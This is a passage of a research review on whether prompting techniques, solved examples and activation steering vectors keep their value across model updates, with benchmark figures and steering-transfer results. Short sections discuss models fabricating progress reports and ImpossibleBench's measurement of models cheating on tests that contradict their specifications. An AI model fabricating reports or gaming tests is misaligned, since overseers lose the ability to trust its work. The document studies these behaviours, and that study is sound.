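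The 31-problem gap between Sculpting and the step-by-step prompt on the full set is even stronger evidence of a difference. The p-value would be below 0.01 even if the two prompts never failed on the same problem.

Khan's marking method may explain part of the 2.4-point gain. The marking program looks first for the words "Final Answer:", then for a boxed answer, and otherwise takes the last number in the reply. Only Sculpting requires the words "Final Answer:". If a correct reply to the bare question ended "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)", the program would read the answer as 40 and mark it wrong. Khan reports that the program parsed more than 99% of replies, so this probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

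Khan gives the model's identifier as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Either the identifier is wrong or the results describe something other than the released model.

OpenAI's o1 models, from September 2024, are a better test because they were trained to reason before answering. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, tested published techniques for software tasks on GPT-4o and o1-mini. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 90.4% to 91.5%. o1-mini's score went from 93.9% to 94.1%, which was not a significant difference. The intervention on o1-mini was slightly different, because OpenAI did not let users make the model write out its chain of thought, so the researchers pasted in reasoning by GPT-4o instead.

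The two models differed more when summarizing code in one sentence. Another language model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. For Python code, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's average from 3.71 to 4.31 but barely changed o1-mini's, which went from 4.12 to 4.09. Asking the model to find and correct faults in its own summary raised GPT-4o's average to 4.46 and lowered o1-mini's to 3.71. The effect was reversed, but o1-mini is a different kind of model rather than just the next version of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues also note that o1-mini's outputs tend to be longer, which could easily hurt a summary that has to fit in one sentence.

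Prompts can still affect how much such a model reasons. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview medical questions and told it either to answer as quickly as possible or to take its time. Telling it to take its time produced more reasoning and generally higher accuracy. Reasoning still helped, then, but o1-preview did not need a prompt to start it.

### Solved examples

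The strongest evidence that a few-shot gain can shrink comes from a study designed for another purpose. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025, *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*) gave six models transcripts of mathematics lessons and asked them to label what the teachers were doing, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for reasons. They measured agreement with expert labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The baseline prompt defined each label, and the fullest prompt added every example from the human coders' manual, 3 to 13 per label.

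Two of the models were successive versions of Google's Gemini. The examples raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.57 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.48 to 0.54 on Gemini 3 Pro. The gain fell from 0.19 to 0.06, mostly because the baseline was higher. Kappa with the examples also dropped by 0.03, so someone who upgraded and kept the prompt would have gotten slightly worse labels by this measure. By F1, another common score for labelling tasks, the two versions tied at 0.59 with the examples.

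The change in gain, 0.13, is much too large to be sampling noise. The published confidence intervals, based on 13,239 utterances, imply a standard error of about 0.015 for the change. The true standard error is probably larger because utterances from the same lesson resemble one another, but it would have to be more than four times as large to put the result in doubt. The study can't show whether other examples, chosen for Gemini 3 Pro, would have helped it more.

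Examples helped some of the other four models much more than others, even though the models are about the same age. The full set of examples raised kappa by 0.10 on Claude Opus 4.5 and by 0.12 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It raised kappa by only 0.02 on GPT-5 and lowered it by 0.01 on o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-5 did better with three examples per label (0.51) than with the full set (0.49).

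Nori and colleagues similarly found that five solved examples lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Across all their medical tests, examples had inconsistent effects and lowered performance on average. They suspect that several similar questions in the prompt confused the model. With the results for o3 and GPT-5, this makes it fairly likely that OpenAI's reasoning models benefit less from a handful of examples than GPT-4 did, at least on questions whose format is already clear.

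One example can still raise scores a lot when the expected output format is unclear. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to translate functions from Python to Java. Without an example, GPT-4o scored 0% and o1-mini 8.5%. With one, they scored 77.6% and 80.3%. Both models could already translate the code, but they tended to wrap it in a complete class when the tests expected a single function. When translating from Java to Python, both scored about 94% without an example, and adding one made almost no difference.

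A gain of this kind is weak evidence of the model's skill. It should last as long as the test requires something the prompt doesn't state, but adding a sentence that describes the required format might remove it. Someone who saw only the Python-to-Java scores could easily conclude that few-shot prompting helps reasoning models as much as it helped earlier models.

### Repeated attempts and outside feedback

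Parts of the same prompting intervention can fare very differently, as with Medprompt, a system that Microsoft researchers built for GPT-4. For each medical question, Medprompt adds similar solved questions to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. It then asks the question several times, changing the order of the answer options, and takes a majority vote. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with five ordinary examples in the prompt, while GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2%, making about half as many errors.

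Nori and colleagues, who included members of the original Medprompt team, found that o1-preview scored 96.0% with only a simple prompt, which was higher than the older model's best score with Medprompt. This probably wasn't because o1-preview had seen the questions in training. On 275 questions from a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended, it scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. There were exceptions, including a test of clinical knowledge on which the older model with Medprompt scored 95.8% and o1-preview scored 93.6%.

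Part of Medprompt still helped o1-preview. When Nori and colleagues tested its parts separately, the examples tended to hurt, but voting over several attempts improved the results on every test. This makes sense if a model's errors vary between attempts, because a vote then cancels some of them, however the model learned to reason. Voting also raises the cost. Nori and colleagues estimate that running MedQA cost about $5 for 88% accuracy with GPT-4o and examples, $50 for 92% with GPT-4o and Medprompt, and $500 for 96% with five votes from o1-preview.

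In programming, the results of running the code play a similar role. AgentCoder, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, has one copy of the model write code and another write tests, then runs the tests and returns any failures for correction. This raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 90.4% to 96.3%. When the researchers removed the test results and the rounds of correction but kept the rest of the prompting, the score fell to 87.8%, which is below the baseline, so the roles and instructions did not help by themselves.

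On o1-mini, AgentCoder raised the score from 93.9% to 95.1%, a gain of two problems in 164. With so few errors left to correct, it is hard to tell whether feedback had become less useful. Wang and colleagues also report that prompting gains on GPT-4o are notably smaller than on earlier models, but they took the earlier gains from other papers without rerunning the older models. Differences in set-up could account for some of the decline.

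Feedback helps a model only when the feedback is correct. UniTrans, a translation system that has the model write its own tests, lowered o1-mini's Java-to-Python translation score from 94.3% to 90.8%. Wang and colleagues checked the output by hand and found that some of these tests misrepresented the original program. Another system, LostinTransl, raised the score to 97.8%, but it used the benchmark's own tests to find and repair errors. Because this gave the model information about the tests it had to pass, we shouldn't treat the whole gain as capability that a better prompt revealed.

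### Models released in 2026

We found no controlled comparison of successive 2026 releases with and without the same prompting techniques. The studies that include 2026 models mostly compare different models with one another.

In the largest study, *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models on 350 quantum programming tasks with seven prompt set-ups. Chain-of-thought prompting was the best set-up for three models and lowered the scores of most others. Two of the three were GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers describe as reasoning models. This counts against the simple view that models trained to reason don't benefit from being prompted to do so. Averaged over all 16 models, chain-of-thought prompting scored 56.3% and prompting with five solved examples scored 57.8%, so neither had a large advantage. The ranking doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex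 gained more or less from chain-of-thought prompting than its predecessor would have.

A test of automatic prompt rewriting found no clear gains, but it was far too small to rule them out. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) optimised prompts for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on two sets of 40 and 49 cases. The largest change was a rise from 37% to 45% for Opus 4.7 on the larger set (p = 0.41). With so few cases and what appears to be an unpaired comparison, the study could reliably detect only gains of around 30 percentage points or more.

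*ArguAgent* (2026) describes a prompt for grading students' scientific arguments that worked almost equally well on GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-5.1. Its agreement with human graders was 0.686 and 0.687 respectively, where 1 is perfect. The prompt encodes five principles that the researchers developed by calibrating it against expert judgement. Without a baseline score for each model, we can't tell how much the gain from the prompt changed.

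The evidence that gains fade is therefore strongest for Gemini and OpenAI's reasoning models, though only for particular techniques on particular tasks. For Qwen, the little evidence available suggests that gains are growing. For Mistral, the effects of model size and version can't be separated. The largest gap in the evidence is for Claude, since none of these studies compares a Claude model with its predecessor. Examples still helped Opus 4.5 label lessons at the end of 2025, but we don't know whether they helped the previous Opus more.

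## How does better instruction following change the value of added instructions and of steering?

Developers train new models to follow instructions more closely, and this can change the gain from an old prompt in three ways. The new version may already behave as intended without the prompt, so the prompt adds nothing. It may follow an instruction written to correct an older version so closely that it overcorrects and performs worse. Or it may follow an instruction that earlier versions ignored, so the gain grows. Better instruction following also makes prompting a stronger alternative to activation steering, because a steering vector is only worth using if it works better than a prompt.

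Most of the evidence about prompts comes from guides that OpenAI and Anthropic write for customers moving software to a new model. Both companies can test many versions on private tasks, so their advice is worth taking seriously. But the guides mostly give conclusions without scores, and the companies have an interest in describing new models as needing less help.

### Instructions that the new version no longer needs

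GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default than earlier models, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises customers to revisit instructions like "be concise" when they migrate. Suppose the old version wrote 300 words by default and 150 with the instruction, and the new version writes 150 without it. If the instruction makes no further difference, the user can delete it. If the new version follows the instruction by shortening the answer further, to 70 words, it may leave out something the reader needs. OpenAI doesn't say which happens more often.

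OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* also tells customers to stop putting the current date in the system prompt, because the model already has it. The document doesn't explain how, but training fixed the weights months earlier, so they can't contain today's date. Presumably OpenAI now adds the date to the input. If so, the baseline rose because OpenAI started making the same intervention as its customers, and testing the weights alone would not show the improvement.

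The largest reported cut is in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the company had cut the program's system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" in its coding tests. One old instruction was to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Shihipar explains in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that older models often wrote incorrect comments without such a rule, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would be wrong for some users and some complicated code. The new instruction is to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code.

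An outside observer found a cut of similar size. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter article, describes capturing the prompt that Claude Code sends to each model. With the memory feature on, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 had shrunk by 69%, from 2,686 words to 830.

This is good evidence that the old prompt had become much longer than necessary, but it doesn't mean that 80% of its content was useless. Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. For example, instructions for code review and verification became "skills", files that Claude loads only when a task needs them. "No measurable loss" also depends on the size of the test. With 500 tasks and 7% of outcomes changing, a comparison would often miss a loss of 2 or 3 points. Anthropic doesn't give scores for older models with the short prompt, so we can't calculate how much less the long prompt helps newer models.

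Sometimes a new model version does better without help than the old one did with scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, notes or extra information. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with scaffolding that included extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots. Fable 5 didn't need the scaffolding, though it might have finished faster with it.

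A test that only counts correct answers would miss that kind of benefit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* compares 30 programs that GPT-5 wrote with a vague prompt to 30 it wrote with an optimized one, all meant to find the most frequent words in a large text. Every program gave exact results, so the optimized prompt did not improve accuracy. But the programs written with it used 578 kilobytes of memory at their peak instead of 3,626, and ran in 7.0 seconds instead of 7.9.

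Much of that saving probably came from the optimized prompt's worked example, which was a nearly complete solution to the task, so the prompt supplied the efficient method instead of eliciting it. OpenAI ran both prompts on GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show whether the saving was larger or smaller than on an earlier model.

### Corrections that overshoot

Many old instructions are emphatic because earlier models tended to ignore milder ones. If a model often failed to search the web when it should have, a developer might have written "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so wording like this may now make them use tools when they don't need to. Anthropic recommends the plainer "Use this tool when..."

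Measuring this kind of harm requires test cases where the model shouldn't search as well as cases where it should. Suppose the new version searches in 85% of the cases where it should and 5% of those where it shouldn't, and the emphatic instruction raises these rates to 95% and 40%. A test made up only of questions that need a search would show a gain of 10 percentage points but not the increase in unnecessary searches. Someone who wrote the test while trying to fix the old model's reluctance to search could easily include only those questions.

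Other corrections can waste effort without making the answer worse. Opus 5 checks its own work well without being told to. Anthropic says old instructions to verify can make it check too much, which uses extra time and tokens, and recommends deleting these instructions instead of rewriting them. Fable 5.1 uses fewer bullet points and headings than earlier models, so a paragraph telling it to avoid them can remove structure that the content needs.

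OpenAI describes a similar problem with prompts that prescribe a procedure. Earlier models needed more help staying on track, so developers told them to inspect one record, then another, then compare every field. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts in "a literal and thorough manner", and its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that such instructions can now add noise, keep the model from finding a better approach, or make its answers mechanical. If the first record settles a customer's question, a model that follows the old procedure exactly will still work through the rest.

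OpenAI suggests describing the result instead. A prompt for a customer service assistant might say that the decision must rest on the available policy and account data, and that the assistant should complete any permitted action before replying. OpenAI also suggests keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. Khan's Sculpting prompt, which told the model not to use common sense and stopped helping on gpt-5, may have the same problem.

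Closer instruction following can also expose contradictions between prompts. Shihipar found that a single request to Claude Code could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's message came from different people. A model that overlooked one of these instructions would not have had to reconcile them. According to Anthropic, Claude can usually work out what the user wants, but it has to think more carefully first.

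Solved examples may constrain new models in a similar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Shihipar as saying that the new model is "more imaginative than the examples we give it". Anthropic used to give Claude examples of how to use each tool and now tries to make the tools' options self-explanatory. Yet it still recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. Both pieces of advice can be right, because an example of the wanted output gives the model information it couldn't otherwise have, while an example of tool use may steer the model toward one approach when others would work better.

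How much an old prompt needs to change depends on the update. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. But *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition of Anthropic's guide to the next version, says that existing Fable 5 prompts work well on Fable 5.1 without changes. It also lists some differences in behavior, such as fewer messages to the user between tool calls.

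An old prompt can also fail for reasons unrelated to how well the model follows instructions. Some developers used to write the first words of Claude's answer to force a format or skip an introduction. Since the Claude 4.6 models, a request that does this returns an error. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI now places the contents of one standard instruction field after the rest of the input, so a developer who leaves that field unchanged gives the new model a differently ordered prompt.

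Chain-of-thought prompting can also fail on Fable 5 because asking the model to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a safeguard that declines the request. If the developer has set up a fallback, Anthropic sends declined requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who tested an old chain-of-thought prompt with a fallback would be measuring a mixture of the two models, and might wrongly conclude that reasoning had stopped helping Fable 5.

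### Instructions that earlier versions ignored

An instruction can become more valuable if the new version of a model follows it and the old one didn't. One possible example is an instruction to prevent false progress reports, in which a model says it ran a test or finished a step when it didn't. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim against a tool call result before reporting it. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

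The gain on Fable 5 therefore seems large, but we don't know whether it is larger than on older Claude models. Anthropic gives no rates and doesn't report how those models behaved with the same instruction. Perhaps they didn't follow it, or perhaps it would have worked just as well on them and nobody had tried it.

Programming tasks with no honest solution offer a cleaner test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by making the tests contradict the written specification. A program that passes must have violated the specification, so the pass rate measures cheating. To see how an update changes how much an instruction not to cheat helps, one would run the old and new models on these tasks, with and without the instruction.

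Suppose version 1 cheats on 50% of tasks without the instruction and 45% with it, while version 2 cheats on 50% without it and 5% with it. The instruction's gain, measured in the share of tasks without cheating, rises from 5 points to 45. Version 2 is much easier to control but no more honest by default, so a user who leaves out the instruction will see no improvement. If version 2 instead cheated on 5% of tasks with or without the instruction, the update would have absorbed the gain, and leaving out the instruction would do no harm.

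An instruction can also become more valuable when a model's default behavior moves away from what the user wants. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and told customers who had liked the extra effort of earlier models that they might now have to ask for it. GPT-5.5 is more direct by default, so OpenAI says conversational products may need explicit instructions to be warm. The value of the same instruction can change in opposite directions across companies' models. "Be concise" may be unnecessary on GPT-6.2 Astra, but Opus 5 writes longer replies than its predecessors, and Anthropic recommends asking it to be brief.

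Newer models don't follow every kind of instruction better. For Claude models that think too often, Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to respond directly when in doubt. But on Fable 5.2, Anthropic found that an instruction to answer without deliberating didn't stop the model from thinking at medium effort and above. It advises lowering the effort setting instead, which controls how much work the model puts into a reply. This instruction is broken on Fable 5.2 in the sense used here, although lowering effort can still produce the intended behavior.

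### How steering compares with prompting

A steering vector acts directly on the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on the model following a written instruction. AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, is the standard test of whether this is an advantage. The model has to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept. For example, it might have to give a usable pancake recipe that also mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

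Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, describe the scoring. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: how well it expresses the concept, how well it addresses the request, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean penalizes the weakest rating heavily. An answer with 2 for relevance, 2 for fluency and 0.5 for the concept gets an overall score of 1.0, although its ordinary average is 1.5. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. A vector therefore scores poorly if it fills the text with bridges but makes the model ignore the recipe.

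The table gives average scores for prompting and four kinds of steering. The Gemma results cover 500 concepts and the Qwen results 100.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | not tested | 0.546 | not tested |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
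| Prompt-only vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The mean-difference vector, which is closely related to the CAA vectors described earlier, scored less than half as much as a prompt on both Gemma models. Sparse autoencoder features also did much worse than prompting. AxBench is known as evidence against steering because of how these two methods performed.

RePS (reference-free preference steering), a later method by some of the same researchers, trains a steering vector instead of calculating one from recorded activations. For each request, the training data include an answer that expresses the concept and a neutral answer. Training adjusts the vector, but not the model's weights, so that the steered model prefers the answer with the concept. The vectors beat prompting on Gemma 2 2B but not on the two larger models.

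Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors act on four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt, instead of on every token. This still affects the answer because a transformer stores information about each prompt token and uses it to process every later token. Prompt-only vectors did better than RePS on all three models. They also did better than prompting on Qwen2.5 32B, but only by 0.04, and that result comes from one layer of one model.

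How well steering works depends heavily on how the vectors are trained. On Gemma 2 9B, vectors trained with a simpler objective than the one RePS uses scored 0.024 when researchers fixed the steering strength at 1 during training, and 0.788 when they varied it. Someone who had tried only the fixed strength would have wrongly concluded that steering was almost useless on that model.

Bao and colleagues also found a way to avoid searching for the best strength separately for each vector. They train the strength α and the direction v together. If training changes them by Δα and Δv, the push αv changes by

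(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

Each term stays at a useful size as the model's hidden size n grows if the learning rate of α scales with √n and that of v scales with 1/√n, given suitable starting values. The researchers still have to tune a few settings for each layer of each model, but not for each vector. This could considerably reduce the work of rebuilding a large set of vectors after a model update.

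### Why better instruction following raises the bar

A user who can either steer or prompt should compare the steered score with the best prompted score. The score without any intervention is less relevant, since few people would build a vector if one sentence did the job as well. The advantage of steering is therefore

A = S(with vector) − S(with prompt)

and it can fall even when the vector works better than before.

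The prompted score was 0.377 higher on the 9-billion-weight Gemma model than on the 2-billion-weight one, but the RePS score was only 0.136 higher. As a result, the advantage of RePS over prompting fell from +0.058 to −0.183. The advantage of prompt-only vectors fell from +0.105 to −0.170. The two models are different sizes in the same family, so these results show how capability can change the comparison between steering and prompting, not what an ordinary update does.

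Prompting probably gains more because the model itself determines how to carry out the instruction. A model that follows instructions better can mention the bridge where it fits and keep the rest of the recipe intact. An ordinary steering vector pushes in the same direction at every token, regardless of the sentence's topic. A vector applied only to the prompt leaves the model more control over how the concept appears in the response, which may be why prompt-only vectors come closest to prompting on Qwen and the larger Gemma.

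Prompting may not keep improving indefinitely. It scored about the same on Qwen2.5 32B as on Gemma 2 9B, and prompt-only vectors scored higher on Qwen. But the two models come from different families and the tests covered different numbers of concepts, so we can't attribute these results to model size.

Steering also damaged other abilities more. Bao and colleagues had the models solve school math problems while expressing a concept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Both kinds of vector were trained on the same preference objective.

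| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Prompting lowered math scores by 18 points on the smallest model but by less than 4 on the largest. Vectors applied at every token left all three models unable to do the problems. The math prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, much longer than those in the main test, and prompting was better on them at expressing the concept without spoiling the answer. On Qwen2.5 32B, prompting scored 1.47 overall and the prompt-only vector scored 1.08, although the vector had been slightly ahead on short requests.

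Bao and colleagues suggest that larger models have less trouble combining a concept with another task. Their math results support this, but their multiple-choice results don't. Prompting lowered the smallest model's multiple-choice score by 0.3 points, Gemma 2 9B's by 11.9 and Qwen2.5 32B's by 10.2. The smallest model's drop may be smaller partly because it scored only 54% without any intervention, so its score had less room to fall.

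Prompting also outperformed steering in a test from cognitive science, though its advantage was less complete than the paper's summary suggests. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two round objects was more like a third. For example, an orange is like a tennis ball in size but like a pumpkin in kind. The researchers either named the relevant property in the prompt or used a neutral prompt and steered the model towards that property. On Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, prompting gave more correct answers than any kind of steering vector, for both size and kind. None of the vectors were trained as in RePS, so the results are weak evidence about the best that steering can do.

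Studdiford and colleagues also used the models' answers to arrange the 46 objects on a map, and compared it with a map based on human answers. Prompting produced maps closer to the human one than steering did for judgments of kind, but had no significant advantage for judgments of size. Telling Qwen to judge by size lowered its map's correlation with the human map from 0.57 to 0.34. With only 46 objects, this drop may be partly noise, but an instruction can evidently produce more correct answers without making the model's pattern of judgments more human.

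### Where steering may still have an advantage

The case for steering is strongest when a prompt doesn't reliably control the model, such as when the prompt conflicts with something else in the input. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini add text to the test requests demanding that the answer avoid the target concept. Prompting was the least robust to these demands, and vectors trained with the preference objective and applied at every token at full strength were the most robust.

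Those vectors also reduced math scores to less than 7%. The two results probably have the same cause, which is that the vector keeps steering the model regardless of what the user writes or what the task requires. Lowering the vector's strength helped the model's other abilities recover but made it less resistant to the demands. Prompt-only vectors were a better compromise, with more resistance than prompting and much less damage than vectors applied at every token.

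This resistance is useful when a user is trying to get around a developer's safety rule, but when a user doesn't want to read about bridges, the model should drop the subject, as the prompted model does. A newer model might handle both cases with a prompt alone if its training taught it which of the developer's instructions a user may override. We can't tell from the experiment, because it used models from 2024 and treated every concept alike.

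Steering might also help where a model ignores an instruction, as Fable 5.2 does when told not to deliberate. Only Anthropic could test this, since nobody outside the company has access to the model's activations. To be worth using, a steering vector would have to work better than lowering the effort setting, which is far simpler.

The remaining possible advantage of a vector is that it adds no text for the model to notice. Text in the prompt can have unintended effects. For example, Anthropic found that showing Fable 5 how many tokens it had left could lead it to cut its work short or suggest starting a new session. However, a model may still be able to detect a vector, and some models can recover from steering partway through an answer. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Studdiford and colleagues tested whether their models noticed the intervention.

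## Does a steering vector made for one version work on the next?

Whether a steering vector works on the next version depends mainly on how much the two versions share. If both come from the same pretrained model, the old vector usually keeps part of its effect, though sometimes only a small part. If the developer trained the new version from scratch, the old vector will probably fail, because the two models use different internal coordinates. Researchers can translate a vector from one model's coordinates to the other's, but this works well for some behaviors and not at all for others, and building a new vector is usually easier.

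Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the evidence comes from models with open weights.

### Same pretrained model, different post-training

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, moved vectors between models that share a pretrained base. They trained these vectors with reinforcement learning instead of computing them from contrasting prompts. They started with a vector of zeros at every layer and adjusted only the vectors, not the model's weights, to make the model solve more math problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six math tests from 14.3% to 42.9%, nearly as much as training all the weights (43.8%). Part of that gain probably comes from making the model's choice of tokens less random, since the model without vectors scored 24.8% when it always picked the most likely next token instead of sampling.

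To measure transfer, they compared the gain from another model's vectors with the gain from the recipient's own:

T = [S(donor's vectors) − S(no vectors)] / [S(own vectors) − S(no vectors)]

All scores are for the recipient. A T of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, 0 means they have no effect, and a negative value means they lower the score. For example, if the recipient's own vectors raise its score from 20% to 40%, a T of 0.55 means the borrowed ones raise it to 31%.

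| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The base model comes out of pretraining. The instruct model is the assistant made from it, and the math model is the base after further training on mathematics. Vectors kept some of their effect in 13 of the 14 transfers, but the amount they kept ranged from almost none to almost all.

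Steering vectors kept more of their effect when moved from a base model to the instruct model (55% to 94%) than in the other direction (28% to 38%). Perhaps vectors trained on an instruct model rely on abilities that the base model doesn't have yet. The higher figures are more relevant to updates, which go from an older model to a newer one, but only if the new version was trained from the old one.

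Developers can also redo the post-training from the pretrained model. The old and new versions then both come from the same pretrained model, like the instruct and math models here. Transfers between those two were the worst in the table, with an average T of 0.06. Vectors may transfer better across an ordinary update, because two successive assistants are probably more alike than an assistant and a math specialist.

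T also doesn't show how many points a vector adds. Suppose an update itself provides most of the gain that steering used to add, so the new version's own vectors raise its score by only one point. An old vector with a T of 0.94 would then add less than a point.

A prompt may be able to reproduce some of a vector's effect on the next version. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer mostly makes the model start its answer with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Adding "Step" gave a smaller improvement on Llama. Text doesn't depend on a model's internal coordinates, so it may be worth finding out what an old vector did and trying to do the same with a prompt.

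### Separately trained models

Given the earlier rotation argument, there is no reason to expect separate training runs to arrive at the same internal coordinates, even if they use the same data.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on very small models. One was a toy transformer with 104,448 weights that tracks whether brackets are correctly nested. The others were nine versions of Pythia-70m, each from a separate training run and each with about 71 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B is more than a hundred times larger than these.

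McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia model and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation. On the other models, average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. McCann then ran the same text through both models of a pair and found the rotation R that best lined up their activations, by minimizing

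‖A₂R − A₁‖

where each row of A₁ and A₂ holds the two models' activations for the same token. After rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations were as large as one would expect if each model had chosen its coordinates at random. The distance between a rotation and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place, satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where d is the hidden size and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr(R) is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2d). Pythia-70m has a hidden size of 512, which gives 32.00. The average measured distance was 31.99.

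This is good evidence that the coordinates differ, but weaker evidence that they differ only by a rotation. On the toy model, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 even on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation that matched only the overall shape of the data could therefore score almost as well as one that matched individual concepts. McCann also checked whether the same features responded to the same text in two Pythia models. Rotation raised the average correlation from nearly zero, but only to between 0.25 and 0.44.

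Autoencoders trained on different Pythia models had very similar feature directions before any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with random coordinates. Their average cosine similarity was above 0.9 at most layers, while even the best matches among a few thousand directions should reach only about 0.2 if the coordinates were unrelated. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random directions, which moved little during training.

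Coordinates can also drift within one training run. An autoencoder trained on a Pythia model after 3,000 steps scored 0.91 on that model but −0.86 on the same model after 143,000 steps. Rotation raised the later score to 0.73. But at 3,000 steps the model had completed only 2% of its training. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000 of the toy model's training, the score stayed above 0.90 without correction. This fits the finding that vectors often still work after post-training, which starts from a finished pretrained model.

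### What happens to an untranslated vector

McCann also built three steering vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, on one Pythia model and added them unchanged to the other models. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and says in one place that the vectors act with inverted sign.

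The experiment doesn't show that the vector's effect changed sign. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are but not the direction of the change. A vector for positive sentiment could score highly by making the text negative or incoherent. A random vector of the same length might have had much the same effect, so the result is better evidence that the vector disrupted the model's output than that its effect reversed.

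In the toy models, how well steering transferred depended on the vector. These models shared the weights that read the input and produce the output, so some directions had the same meaning in all of them. A vector that changed the model's count of open brackets worked about as well on the other models as on its own. Another needed about four times the strength on the other models, and a third lowered their accuracy at a strength that had no effect on its own model. New pretraining runs would not normally share these weights.

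McCann recommends rotating a vector before using it on another model, but doesn't report a steering test with a rotated vector. Other researchers have tested a similar method on larger models.

### Translating a vector

A rotation requires both models to have the same hidden size. A more general method uses an affine map, which is a matrix A plus a constant vector b. Researchers run the same text through both models, record the activations at one layer of each, and choose A and b so that

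h_new ≈ A h_old + b

A doesn't have to be square. To go from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, it has 2,304 columns and 3,584 rows. A steering vector is a difference between two states, so the constant cancels:

(A h⁺ + b) − (A h⁻ + b) = A(h⁺ − h⁻) = Av

The translated vector is therefore Av. The text used to fit the map doesn't have to relate to the behavior, so one map can in principle translate any number of vectors.

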